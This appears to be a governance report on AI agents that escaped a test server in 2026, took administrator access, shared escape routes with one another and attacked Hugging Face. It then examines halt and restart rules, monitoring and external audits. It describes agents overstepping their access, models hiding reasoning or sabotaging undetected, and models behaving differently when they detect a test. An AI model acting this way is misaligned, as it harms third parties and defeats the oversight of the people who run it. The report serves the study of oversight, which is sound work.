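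The agents, which by then had administrator-level control of the server, carried on for another week and overloaded it on July 4. The next day, responders found unauthorised changes that only an administrator could have made. They opened a security incident, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7, after responders rebuilt the server and blocked the route they knew about. At 00:06 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) on July 8, agents reached the internet again.

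OpenAI restarted the evaluations because it had repaired the server. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board, although one team had noticed it in May and the on-call staff had seen it in June. If they had known that agents had spent weeks finding ways out and sharing them with one another, they might have asked whether the agents would find another. There is no public evidence that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) heard about any of this before the attack on Hugging Face.

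### July 19 to 29: detection and shutdown

Agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. About 700 of them took part, according to Not For Private Gain. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

OpenAI's security tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19, about unusual use of the server's credentials. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's cloud storage. On July 20, responders found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and told Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

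OpenAI (2026) wrote in its disclosure that it was "regularly briefing" the SSC on its new security controls and their impact, and that the committee was overseeing the review of the incident. Neither statement shows that the committee ordered or approved a halt. According to the technical report, incident responders stopped the evaluation and teams reported regularly to executives, but the report does not identify a single person in charge.

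OpenAI took days to stop everything after deciding to do so. Staff reported on July 23 that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of others derived from it. On July 29, staff found one more checkpoint from the family still running and shut that down too. A review board that orders a halt may therefore need to ask for a list of every running copy, and ask again a week later. OpenAI is building tools that can find and stop evaluations across the company by type of model or task.

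### August: the freeze, the pause and the largest run

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI froze the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a limited way of running code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed each workload separately, with safety and alignment research given priority. Some workloads could resume under the new controls, while others needed more changes first. OpenAI has described the conditions for resuming in general terms, including restricted networks and monitoring, but has not said who judged whether a workload met them.

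On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded from several days of tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in Astra. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes such judgements, although OpenAI did not mention the group in its announcement the next day. Astra had played no part in the July attack. OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not meet its stricter security requirements.

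OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning became public on August 18. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that this was the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, told reporters that OpenAI wanted to be "extremely confident" that it understood and could measure what its models were able to do. The company has not given the exact dates of the pause, or said who ordered it or whether the SSC was consulted.

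OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer. It used smaller runs to see how models behaved and to test the safeguards, and restarted the large run on August 28, once its new requirements were in place. OpenAI announced this on September 1, along with encouraging results for Astra. In a simulation of the July evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never tried. That is good evidence about Astra, but the large run was for later versions, which could behave differently.

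OpenAI did not name who approved the restart. It wrote that its response to the incident went through its usual safety governance, meaning the SAG and the SSC. The SSC may have approved the restart or only heard about it afterwards. If its approval right covers training as well as releases, OpenAI needed its agreement to restart.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's new emergency procedure starts with simple software detectors that check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive AI investigators, which review the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. A likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers the emergency page described earlier, at any hour. The safety, security and research teams then have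 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false, or they must pause the activity.

Under the new rule, work stops when nobody is sure whether an alarm is real. On June 27, staff continued the evaluation because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule would have required them to prove the alarm false before continuing, which they couldn't have done because it was real. On July 19, a pause half an hour after the alert would have come at 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

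This assumes that both alerts would have counted as severe, which is uncertain. They came from a general security tool, but the rule applies to the most serious alerts from OpenAI's newer monitoring. That kind of monitoring did not run on the July evaluations. OpenAI estimated in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

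The wording could also allow a repeat of June 27. Responders that day had an explanation for the alarm, and a tired engineer could easily treat an explained alarm as a false one. OpenAI should define a false alarm as one where the model did not do what the monitor reported. Under that definition, "It was only trying to pass the test" would be a reason to pause, because it concedes that the model did what was reported.

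It is also unclear what happens if the three teams disagree or if nobody answers the page. OpenAI is working on software that would automatically end an evaluation if staff do not respond soon enough. In the long term, it wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without human involvement. It may be getting closer to this, since the headline of the Japanese news report on its November paper gives a stopping time of 35 seconds or less.

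The monitors may also miss things, and a rule about responding to alerts doesn't help if there is no alert. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage without getting caught, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra tends to do this unprompted.

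The 30-minute rule covers only stopping a run, not restarting it. OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, described that May in its Frontier Governance Framework, which covered how to rate an incident's severity and which teams to notify. The plan evidently did not settle who was in charge when a model misbehaved in a test, because on August 26 OpenAI promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and "who can stop a run or approve restarting it". The largest run restarted two days later. OpenAI does not appear to have published the names or job titles of the people who can approve a restart.

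### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misconfigured test environment, run by an outside firm, that let the models onto the internet. The UK AI Security Institute reported a fourth case on August 4, in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model then took actions that nobody had authorised.

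On August 19, Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, it revealed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. That pause had probably begun before August 19. Anthropic's earlier statement may have referred to the guardrails on its released models, which were switched off in the tests that went wrong.

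Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had also paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests of them. AInauten's summary of that story, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, adds that most reinforcement learning had resumed by then, while some high-risk training environments were waiting for a manual review and better monitoring. Anthropic therefore restarted work piece by piece, as OpenAI did. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves development decisions and would be the obvious person to approve a restart, but there is no public confirmation that the officer did so.

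Anthropic's new alarm system scans a model's actions, blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape or exploit the test environment, and ends the task before alerting a human, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. This avoids the half-hour in which OpenAI's responders decide and the agents can keep working. But the software ends only one task, and the same model may be trying the same thing in a thousand others, so someone still has to decide whether to stop the whole run.

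Meta has disclosed less. In early August it reported that a model in development had hacked another organisation's system after an independent testing company misconfigured its set-up, according to a news article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). Meta's framework calls for stopping development when risk is critical, but the company does not appear to have explained who would stop a test at an outside firm at night. Both Meta and Anthropic had accidents on other companies' computers, which a developer can't shut down, so it needs to be able to cut off the tester's access to the model.

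Google does not appear to have announced a training pause or published a comparable emergency procedure. Its framework requires a governance body to approve a safety case before a release, but this does little to help when a test is already going wrong.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. He also wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions by individual companies, and better controls to prevent incidents. The summer's events support his case for predictable pacing, because both companies chose when to pause, how much to pause and when to resume, and outsiders learned of the training pauses when they were over or nearly over.

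### When is a halt worth the cost?

A halt is worth ordering when the probability of harm, multiplied by its size, is greater than the loss the delay would cause. This assumes that the halt would prevent the harm.

The difficult part is *p*, the chance that an alarm is real. Suppose a developer carries out 1,000 runs and 1% of them are dangerous. Its monitor catches 90% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. (All these figures are invented.)

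| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Safe runs | about 20 | about 970 | 990 |
| Total | about 29 | about 971 | 1,000 |

Only nine of the 29 alerts (about 31%) are real. The monitor is fairly accurate, but safe runs outnumber dangerous ones by so much that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than real ones.

Pausing after an alert can be worthwhile even though most alerts are false. If a pause costs $1 million, a 31% chance of danger justifies it whenever a dangerous run would do more than about $3.2 million of harm. If each dangerous run would do $10 million of harm, pausing after all 29 alerts would cost $29 million and prevent $90 million of harm.

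A quick check makes stopping by default cheaper. If responders can rule out 15 of the 20 false alarms within half an hour, they pause the remaining 14 runs, nine of them dangerous, for $14 million. If runs instead continued unless responders could prove them dangerous, and they could prove this for only four of the nine in half an hour, they would pause four runs for $4 million and suffer $50 million of harm from the other five. Stopping by default is better here because proof takes time and the harm is much larger than the cost of a pause. If a pause cost $20 million and each dangerous run still caused $10 million of harm, the developer would do better to let the runs continue.

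The calculation leaves out the harm agents do during the half-hour, and that harm is the argument for Anthropic's approach of blocking first. It also assumes that responders never dismiss a real alarm by mistake. After enough false alarms, they may start to expect the next one to be false. A developer can reduce this problem by improving the monitor, or by having people who are not on call recheck a sample of the dismissed alarms.

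If a second alert is independent of the first, it raises the chance that the run is dangerous from 31% to about 95%. OpenAI had alerts linked to the same kind of evaluation on June 27 and July 5. They were not independent, so 95% is too high for that case, but by July 7 the danger was far above the usual level. A rule for restarting should take a run's history into account.

One reason to be careful with the formula is that the developer may not count all the harm. Hugging Face and its users suffered much of the harm from the July attack. In the example, a company that counts only a tenth of the harm will not pause until the total reaches about $32 million, ten times the right figure. This is a good reason to set the rule before an emergency and to let someone outside the research team help write it.

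A developer also can't rely on alarms to decide when to pause if the possible harm is enormous. In the example, a run with no alert still has about a one in a thousand chance of being dangerous. If a dangerous run could do $10 billion of damage, the expected harm from each run without an alert is about $10 million, so a $1 million pause looks worthwhile for every run. The developer needs stronger containment to limit the damage a dangerous run can do, or it needs to stop doing such runs.

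### What clinical trials do

Medical researchers have long had to decide when to stop an experiment that may be hurting people. Many large clinical trials have a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians independent of the sponsor, the company or agency that pays for the trial. The committee reviews the results at set points during the trial. It usually sees which patients received the drug and which received the placebo, while the sponsor and the treating doctors do not.

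The committee follows stopping rules that the researchers fixed before the trial began, partly because repeated checks raise the risk of a false positive. If researchers check the results five times and accept a 5% risk each time, the overall risk rises to about 14%. The rules therefore usually require very strong evidence early on and somewhat less later. Fixing them in advance also helps prevent delay, since people who have spent years on a drug can easily find reasons to wait for more data. Many trials require less evidence to stop for harm than to stop because the drug works.

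The sponsor usually decides whether to stop a trial after the committee makes a recommendation. In the Women's Health Initiative, a US trial of hormone therapy with more than 16,000 women, the committee recommended stopping on May 31, 2002, because the breast cancer results had crossed the limit set in advance and the overall risks outweighed the benefits. The government institute sponsoring the trial stopped it, and the public learned of this in July. Sponsors rarely reject a recommendation to stop for safety, partly because regulators and institutional review boards can stop a trial themselves.

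OpenAI's SAG formally has a similar role, since it advises and management decides. But its members work for the company, and a data monitoring committee has information that the sponsor lacks. The SSC, by contrast, depends on management for its information.

Fixed rules would be easier to copy than independence. OpenAI plans to set severity thresholds for misbehaviour during reinforcement learning. The most serious level would lead to immediate containment, a lower one to changes during training, and the lowest to changes before the next run. If OpenAI published the thresholds, or at least gave them to the SSC in advance, it would be harder to argue during an expensive run that they were too strict.

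However, a data monitoring committee, which may meet every few months, would be far too slow for an AI emergency. AI agents may also look for ways around their controls, which trial patients do not do. The committee has a comparison group and a short list of outcomes to count, but in May 2026 nobody had listed "agents leave each other messages on a server" as an outcome to watch for. Fixed rules therefore need to let someone stop a run simply because it looks strange.

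### Should different people approve the restart?

The events of July 7 are the best argument for separating the two jobs. The people who repair a system know what they have fixed and want to see it working, so they are less likely to look for a fault that nobody has reported. A reviewer from another team might have asked who else had seen odd behaviour from these agents, and the answer was in the company's June records.

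The research team has deadlines to meet, which gives it a conflict of interest much like the chief executive's. A restart, like a release, can usually wait a day for a second opinion.

Drug companies accept that they can stop a trial alone but need others' agreement to restart it. In September 2020, AstraZeneca voluntarily paused its Covid-19 vaccine trials after a participant fell ill. The British trial resumed six days later, once the UK regulator had confirmed that it was safe. The American trial had to wait until late October for the US regulator to agree.

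The arguments against separation are practical. Outsiders may not understand the system well enough to judge the repair, and will then rely on the engineers' description of it. A company with hundreds of frozen workloads would need hundreds of approvals, and reviewers who approve twenty requests a day will soon stop reading them. Delay can also reduce safety, because some of the frozen work is safety research.

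A more serious objection is that a slow restart may discourage people from halting work at all. An engineer who would readily order an hour's pause at 3 a.m. may look harder for a reason to call the alarm false if the pause will mean two weeks of committee meetings. The 30-minute rule depends on engineers judging alarms honestly, so making restarts too difficult could weaken the rule.

A developer can deal with most of this by matching the approval needed for a restart to the reason for the halt. After a false alarm, the people on call should be able to restart the run themselves and record why. After a confirmed breach of a security boundary, someone outside the research team should have to approve the restart, and that person should see all earlier alerts about the same model or evaluation. For the largest runs, or for a model that has already attacked someone, OpenAI could ask the SSC.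 Its members are part-time and can't review every workload, but OpenAI had weeks in August to ask the five of them about one training run.

The approver also needs a different test from the one used to order the halt. Waiting longer is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected harm by more than the delay costs. Suppose a restarted run has a 10% chance of doing $50 million of harm, and another week of testing would cost $1 million and halve that chance. The week would reduce expected harm by $2.5 million, so the developer should wait. If a further week would lower the chance only from 5% to 4%, it would reduce expected harm by $500,000 for the same $1 million, so the developer should restart the run. By asking what another week of testing would reveal, the approver can refuse a hasty restart without halting the run indefinitely.

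## What does an external auditor examine, and what keeps it independent?

External auditors rarely have the power to halt anything, but they give directors and trustees a source of information about safety other than management.

### Four kinds of outside review

People use the word "audit" for four different activities.

An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. For example, an evaluator might test whether a model can break into a well-defended network, which usually requires access only to the model. Even a correct result does no good if the people deciding whether to release the model never read it.

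In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers try to defeat a safeguard, for example by tricking a model into explaining how to make a nerve agent. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves much less because someone with more time or skill might succeed.

An audit in the stricter sense checks whether the company's claims are true and whether the company follows its own rules and other relevant standards. The auditor may repeat some evaluations and attacks, but also reads the records of decisions and interviews the people who made them.

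In an incident investigation, investigators try to find out why something went wrong. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how the research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. The investigators couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

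Audits and investigations can check a decision, not only a model. But an investigation begins only after a failure, so a company that wants to find a bad decision before it does harm needs an audit. On June 27, for example, OpenAI chose to let a cyber evaluation continue. An evaluator could have confirmed that the agents were good at hacking, which was the purpose of the test. Red-teamers might have found the flaws in the server. An auditor with the alert log could have asked the on-call staff why they saw no need to stop.

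### What an audit should cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for such audits. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that could carry out audits, so they have a stake in it, but they openly acknowledge how little of what they propose existed at the time.

Under their definition, auditors verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". Verification alone isn't enough, because a developer could truthfully claim to test its models once a year and still fall short of a sensible standard.

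Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, information security, and harms that emerge from interacting with AI, such as emotional dependence. They leave out broad social changes, such as people losing skills because AI does their work, since these are hard to link to one company's actions.

One argument for having auditors examine the whole company is that an auditor who assesses one model correctly can still be wrong about the developer. The public chatbot may be well controlled while employees use a riskier internal version. The company may change a filter or add a tool a week after the test. Two components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. The public product may be well secured while the servers that store the model's weights are not.

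An auditor examines a company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. Hardware matters because a training run needs a great many chips, so an auditor who can account for the chips can look for undisclosed runs.

### Assurance levels

A statement such as "we found no serious problems" means little unless readers know how thoroughly the auditor looked. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are their own rough estimates.

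| Level | Time | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually weeks, sometimes a few months | Several versions of one model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; other models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals; training and test logs; records of decisions and chip use; staff from several departments | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
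| AAL-3, high | Several years, continuously | All models, relevant staff and safety decisions, as they happen | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on the chips and surprise inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor trusts most of what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and repeats some of the company's tests to check whether it reported them fairly. Only the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are meant to detect a company that is lying. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January they thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if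 serious investment began soon.

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only the same access as ordinary customers. They tested a model once, under a confidential contract, and developers' published accounts often left out the methods and sometimes the evaluator's name. Evaluators looked mainly at models and seldom at the organisations that made them. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits, though they acknowledged that some other professions wouldn't call work at that level an audit.

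Access has improved since then. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call this an embedded assessment, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. The test doesn't match any of the four levels exactly, because three weeks is typical of AAL-1 but the tester worked on live internal systems, which goes beyond what AAL-1 requires.

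### One audit, from claim to report

Suppose a developer has let 2,000 employees use an unreleased model that can write code and browse the web. The chief executive approved this after reading a safety case. It claimed that the company's monitor catches at least 95% of serious attempts by the model to get round its controls. An auditor has three months to check the decision, at roughly AAL-2. (The example is hypothetical.)

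The auditor first establishes exactly what the claim means, including what counts as a serious attempt and whether the 95% figure covers every tool the model can use. Before testing, the auditor writes down which results would contradict the claim, so that nobody can change the criteria later.

The auditor then asks for the safety case and its earlier drafts, the original test logs, a list of every model version in use, records of past alerts, and the notes on the decision, including any objections. The earlier drafts show which warnings were removed during editing.

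An auditor needs to interview people as well as read documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he says. In this case, those people would include the engineer who built the monitor, the staff who answer its alerts, anyone who argued for a delay and the chief executive. The auditor asks each of them what they knew on the day of the decision.

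The auditor then stages 200 attacks. The monitor catches 154 of the 160 that use the coding tool (about 96%) but only 16 of the 40 that use the web browser (40%). The company had tested only the coding tool, so its 95% figure was honest but covered only part of the system. The 95% claim would hold across both tools only if no more than about one attack in 45 came through the browser.

That result concerns the monitor, so the auditor returns to the records to check the decision. The testers had marked the browser as "not yet covered", but someone cut that line from the summary for the chief executive. The audit therefore has two findings that an evaluator with access only to the model would have missed: the evidence doesn't support the claim, and the chief executive decided without a fact that the company's own staff knew.

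The auditor's contract and the law determine what the company must do next. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors in the draft and would keep its objections on record. Charnock and colleagues would make a named senior employee responsible for the response and have the company publish which recommendations it will adopt and how. A serious problem that remained unresolved would go to the board or a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's trust.

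The company's board and senior executives should get the full report, and in some cases regulators should too. Other employees could see a lightly redacted version, and the public would get a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. The auditor should report the browser problem the day it turns up, before these reports are ready, because 2,000 people are still using the model.

Three months is also a long time to leave a bad decision in place. A developer could wait for the audit before acting, which is expensive, or let auditors follow major decisions as they happen, which requires AAL-3.

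### Who chooses the auditor, who pays, and what else is for sale?

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. The lowest grade is self-review, followed by review by a second team under the same managers, and then by a separate organisation that the audited company pays. The top grade goes to an auditor who is appointed and paid by someone other than the company and has an enforceable right of access. Most outside audits of algorithms are one grade below the top.

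A company that chooses its own auditor can pick a lenient one. AI developers have more control than most companies because they also decide who gets access to their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out. Researchers who probe a model without permission may lose their accounts or face legal threats. Anthropic's trust can veto the reviewers of a risk report, which makes it harder for the company to pick lenient ones, but the company still draws up the list of candidates.

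Payment creates a similar problem. Philanthropy and fees from developers fund outside AI assessors. Making the fee independent of the result is an obvious safeguard, but the auditor may still want to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues worry that even unpaid assessors may soften their conclusions to get access to the next model, which is very valuable to a research organisation.

The standard warning is Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. A tough audit could have cost Andersen the consulting income as well. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and its staff shredded Enron documents as investigators began looking into the company.

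Brundage and colleagues suggest limiting how much of an auditor's revenue can come from one client, and mention limits of 10% or 15% used in other fields. Andersen would have met such a limit, because Enron supplied less than 1% of its worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. But Enron mattered far more to the Houston office and the partner in charge of the account, so a better rule would also reflect what the individual auditors stand to lose.

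Banning auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit deals more directly with the Enron problem. In AI, an organisation that helps a developer design its safeguards, or sells it tests to use in training, shouldn't then audit the results. Excluding these organisations is a real loss because the field has so few experts. Brundage and colleagues would let people with some conflicts, such as recent employees of the developer, do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who has no shares in the company.

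Someone other than the developer could also pay for the audit, such as an insurer, a large customer, or a fund run by a regulator, or the money could come from a levy on the whole industry. Insurers have a good reason to want accurate audits, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer pays no more than the policy limit, so it has less reason to care about a disaster whose damage would far exceed that limit. A levy avoids that problem, as long as the developers don't control the body that spends the money.

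### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these questions comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an Indian state where certain heavily polluting plants must submit an audit every year. Normally each plant hires and pays its own auditor. Existing safeguards barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports.

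The experiment covered 473 plants. For 233 of them, chosen at random, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned the auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) in the first year. Other plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was often too little to cover the measurements an audit required.
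- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' earned more.

The remaining 240 plants kept the old system, under which auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For one pollutant, fine particles of dust and soot, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, but 59% were over it according to the engineers' readings. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

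The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), almost entirely because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so the worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest report.

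Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped.

Random assignment would be harder for frontier AI because it requires a pool of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, while only a handful of organisations could audit a frontier developer. Still, choosing at random among three qualified auditors would stop the developer from picking the friendliest. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which would suit AI companies.

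Repeat checks would be harder to apply to AI. An engineer can measure the smoke from a chimney again two weeks later, but an AI developer may have changed its model by then. The developer would have to keep the logs and an exact copy of the model, and let a second team see the same confidential information. That team could work on the company's premises to reduce the risk of leaks. It could repeat 40 attacks on a monitor fairly easily, but it would have more trouble checking whether a chief executive's judgement was reasonable, since no instrument measures that.

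The experiment also relied on a regulator that punished the worst offenders. Honest audits of AI companies may have less effect if a company that does badly faces no penalty. Repeat measurements could expose the numbers Gujarat's auditors invented, but an AI auditor under pressure might instead accept a narrow scope or choose milder words, which repeat measurements wouldn't reveal. The case for paying auditors from a common fund applies to AI better than the 80% figure does.

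### Who may redact, and who may publish?

An audit report, like the papers of OpenAI's safety committee, may contain details that would help an attacker. A company can use the security risk as an excuse to remove an embarrassing finding.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that evaluators embedded at Anthropic should be free to publish their findings. Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves such a right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

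Chiodo's view is too strong, since no responsible auditor would publish a working attack. The word "proprietary" deserves more suspicion, because it could cover almost anything a company knows about its own models. Charnock and colleagues propose a reasonable compromise in which the company gets a narrowly defined right to redact and the evaluator keeps editorial control. The report also states whether the missing material affects its conclusions, so readers would at least know if something important was missing. Brundage and colleagues would send disputes over redactions to arbitration.

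Control over publication matters even more, because it can let a company block an entire report rather than redact parts of it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, citing trade secrets. Radar Digital's summary of that story, *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, while OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information.

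A company veto over publishing audits distorts the public record even if everything published is true. Suppose auditors complete ten audits and four go badly. If companies block three of those four, the public sees seven reports, only one of them bad, and the failure rate appears to be 14% instead of 40%. A simple remedy is to announce each audit when it begins, with its scope and a publication date, so that people can notice if a report is missing.

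### Practical limits

The most immediate problem for external auditing is a shortage of people. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety assessment. The nonprofit METR had between 21 and 50 employees. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, which few organisations could manage.

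A lead auditor could hire security firms, biologists and academics for particular tasks, which Brundage and colleagues think would allow broad coverage at the lower assurance levels. AI can also help, but an AI auditor may miss the same faults as the AI that the company used for its own checks. *Who Audits Whom* models this as correlated errors. If each checker misses a fault with probability *p* and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the chance that both miss it is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). If each misses 10% of faults, both miss 1% when their errors are independent and 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5. An auditor should therefore avoid using the developer's own model to audit the developer.

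Models also change faster than auditors can work, so a three-month audit may describe a model that the company has already replaced. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors examine the company's decision-making once or twice a year, since it changes slowly, and review new models and serious incidents as they arise. Software would monitor for smaller changes, and an audit's conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous embedded assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

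Long stays can make auditors less independent. Chiodo warns that auditors who have a desk at the company and join the staff for drinks on Fridays may find it hard to criticise their new friends, and Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the individuals would help, although some of what they had learned would be lost. Gujarat's three-year limit suggests that rotation achieves little if the company still chooses and pays the auditor.

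Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Charnock and colleagues report that during one phase of training, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to more than 20%. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that models gave somewhat more cautious answers when they believed they were talking to an AI company's employee. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised the person. Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

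Chiodo proposes sampling what models do when they don't detect that they are being observed. Steinhardt objects that sampling doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors can also test copies saved during training, because bad behaviour may be visible halfway through and hidden by the end. The most dependable approach is to check whether the company's controls would hold even if the model tried to defeat them. The auditor in the earlier example did this by staging the attacks, so the result didn't depend on the model behaving naturally.

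Finally, auditors have no agreed standard to audit against. They can use the company's own safety framework, but the company can rewrite it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that existing risk standards call for independent review but offer little guidance on how to secure it. The AI Evaluator Forum, which several evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, has published a first standard called AEF-1. It covers the conduct of audits, including conflicts of interest and auditors' freedom to choose their methods, but doesn't settle how safe a model has to be.

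Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed setting up an industry standards body, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Developers know the technology best, but they would be setting the standards they have to meet. Brundage and colleagues prefer something like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron to inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies. The AI version would be a nonprofit backed by government authority, and many of its board members would come from outside both the AI industry and auditing.

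It could take years to set up. Until then, an auditor can check whether a company told the truth and followed its own rules, and can publish the criteria it used so that others can argue with them.

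## What have outside reviewers found, and did it change decisions?

Outside reviewers published four major assessments of frontier AI between May and December 2026. They found serious weaknesses, but no developer appears to have said publicly that any of these assessments delayed a release or a training run. The traceable effects are smaller. For example, Anthropic revised the text of its risk reports after METR reviewed them, and while collecting records for METR, it found a break-in that its own search had missed.

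### METR's Frontier Risk Report

On May 19, 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, on the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission.

METR set up the project as a pilot, and the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped it negotiate agreements with the companies. Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, led the work, according to the podcaster Wiblin. METR's standard policy is to take no payment from developers for independent assessments, though it says on its website that developers have given it access and tokens, the units they use to measure model usage.

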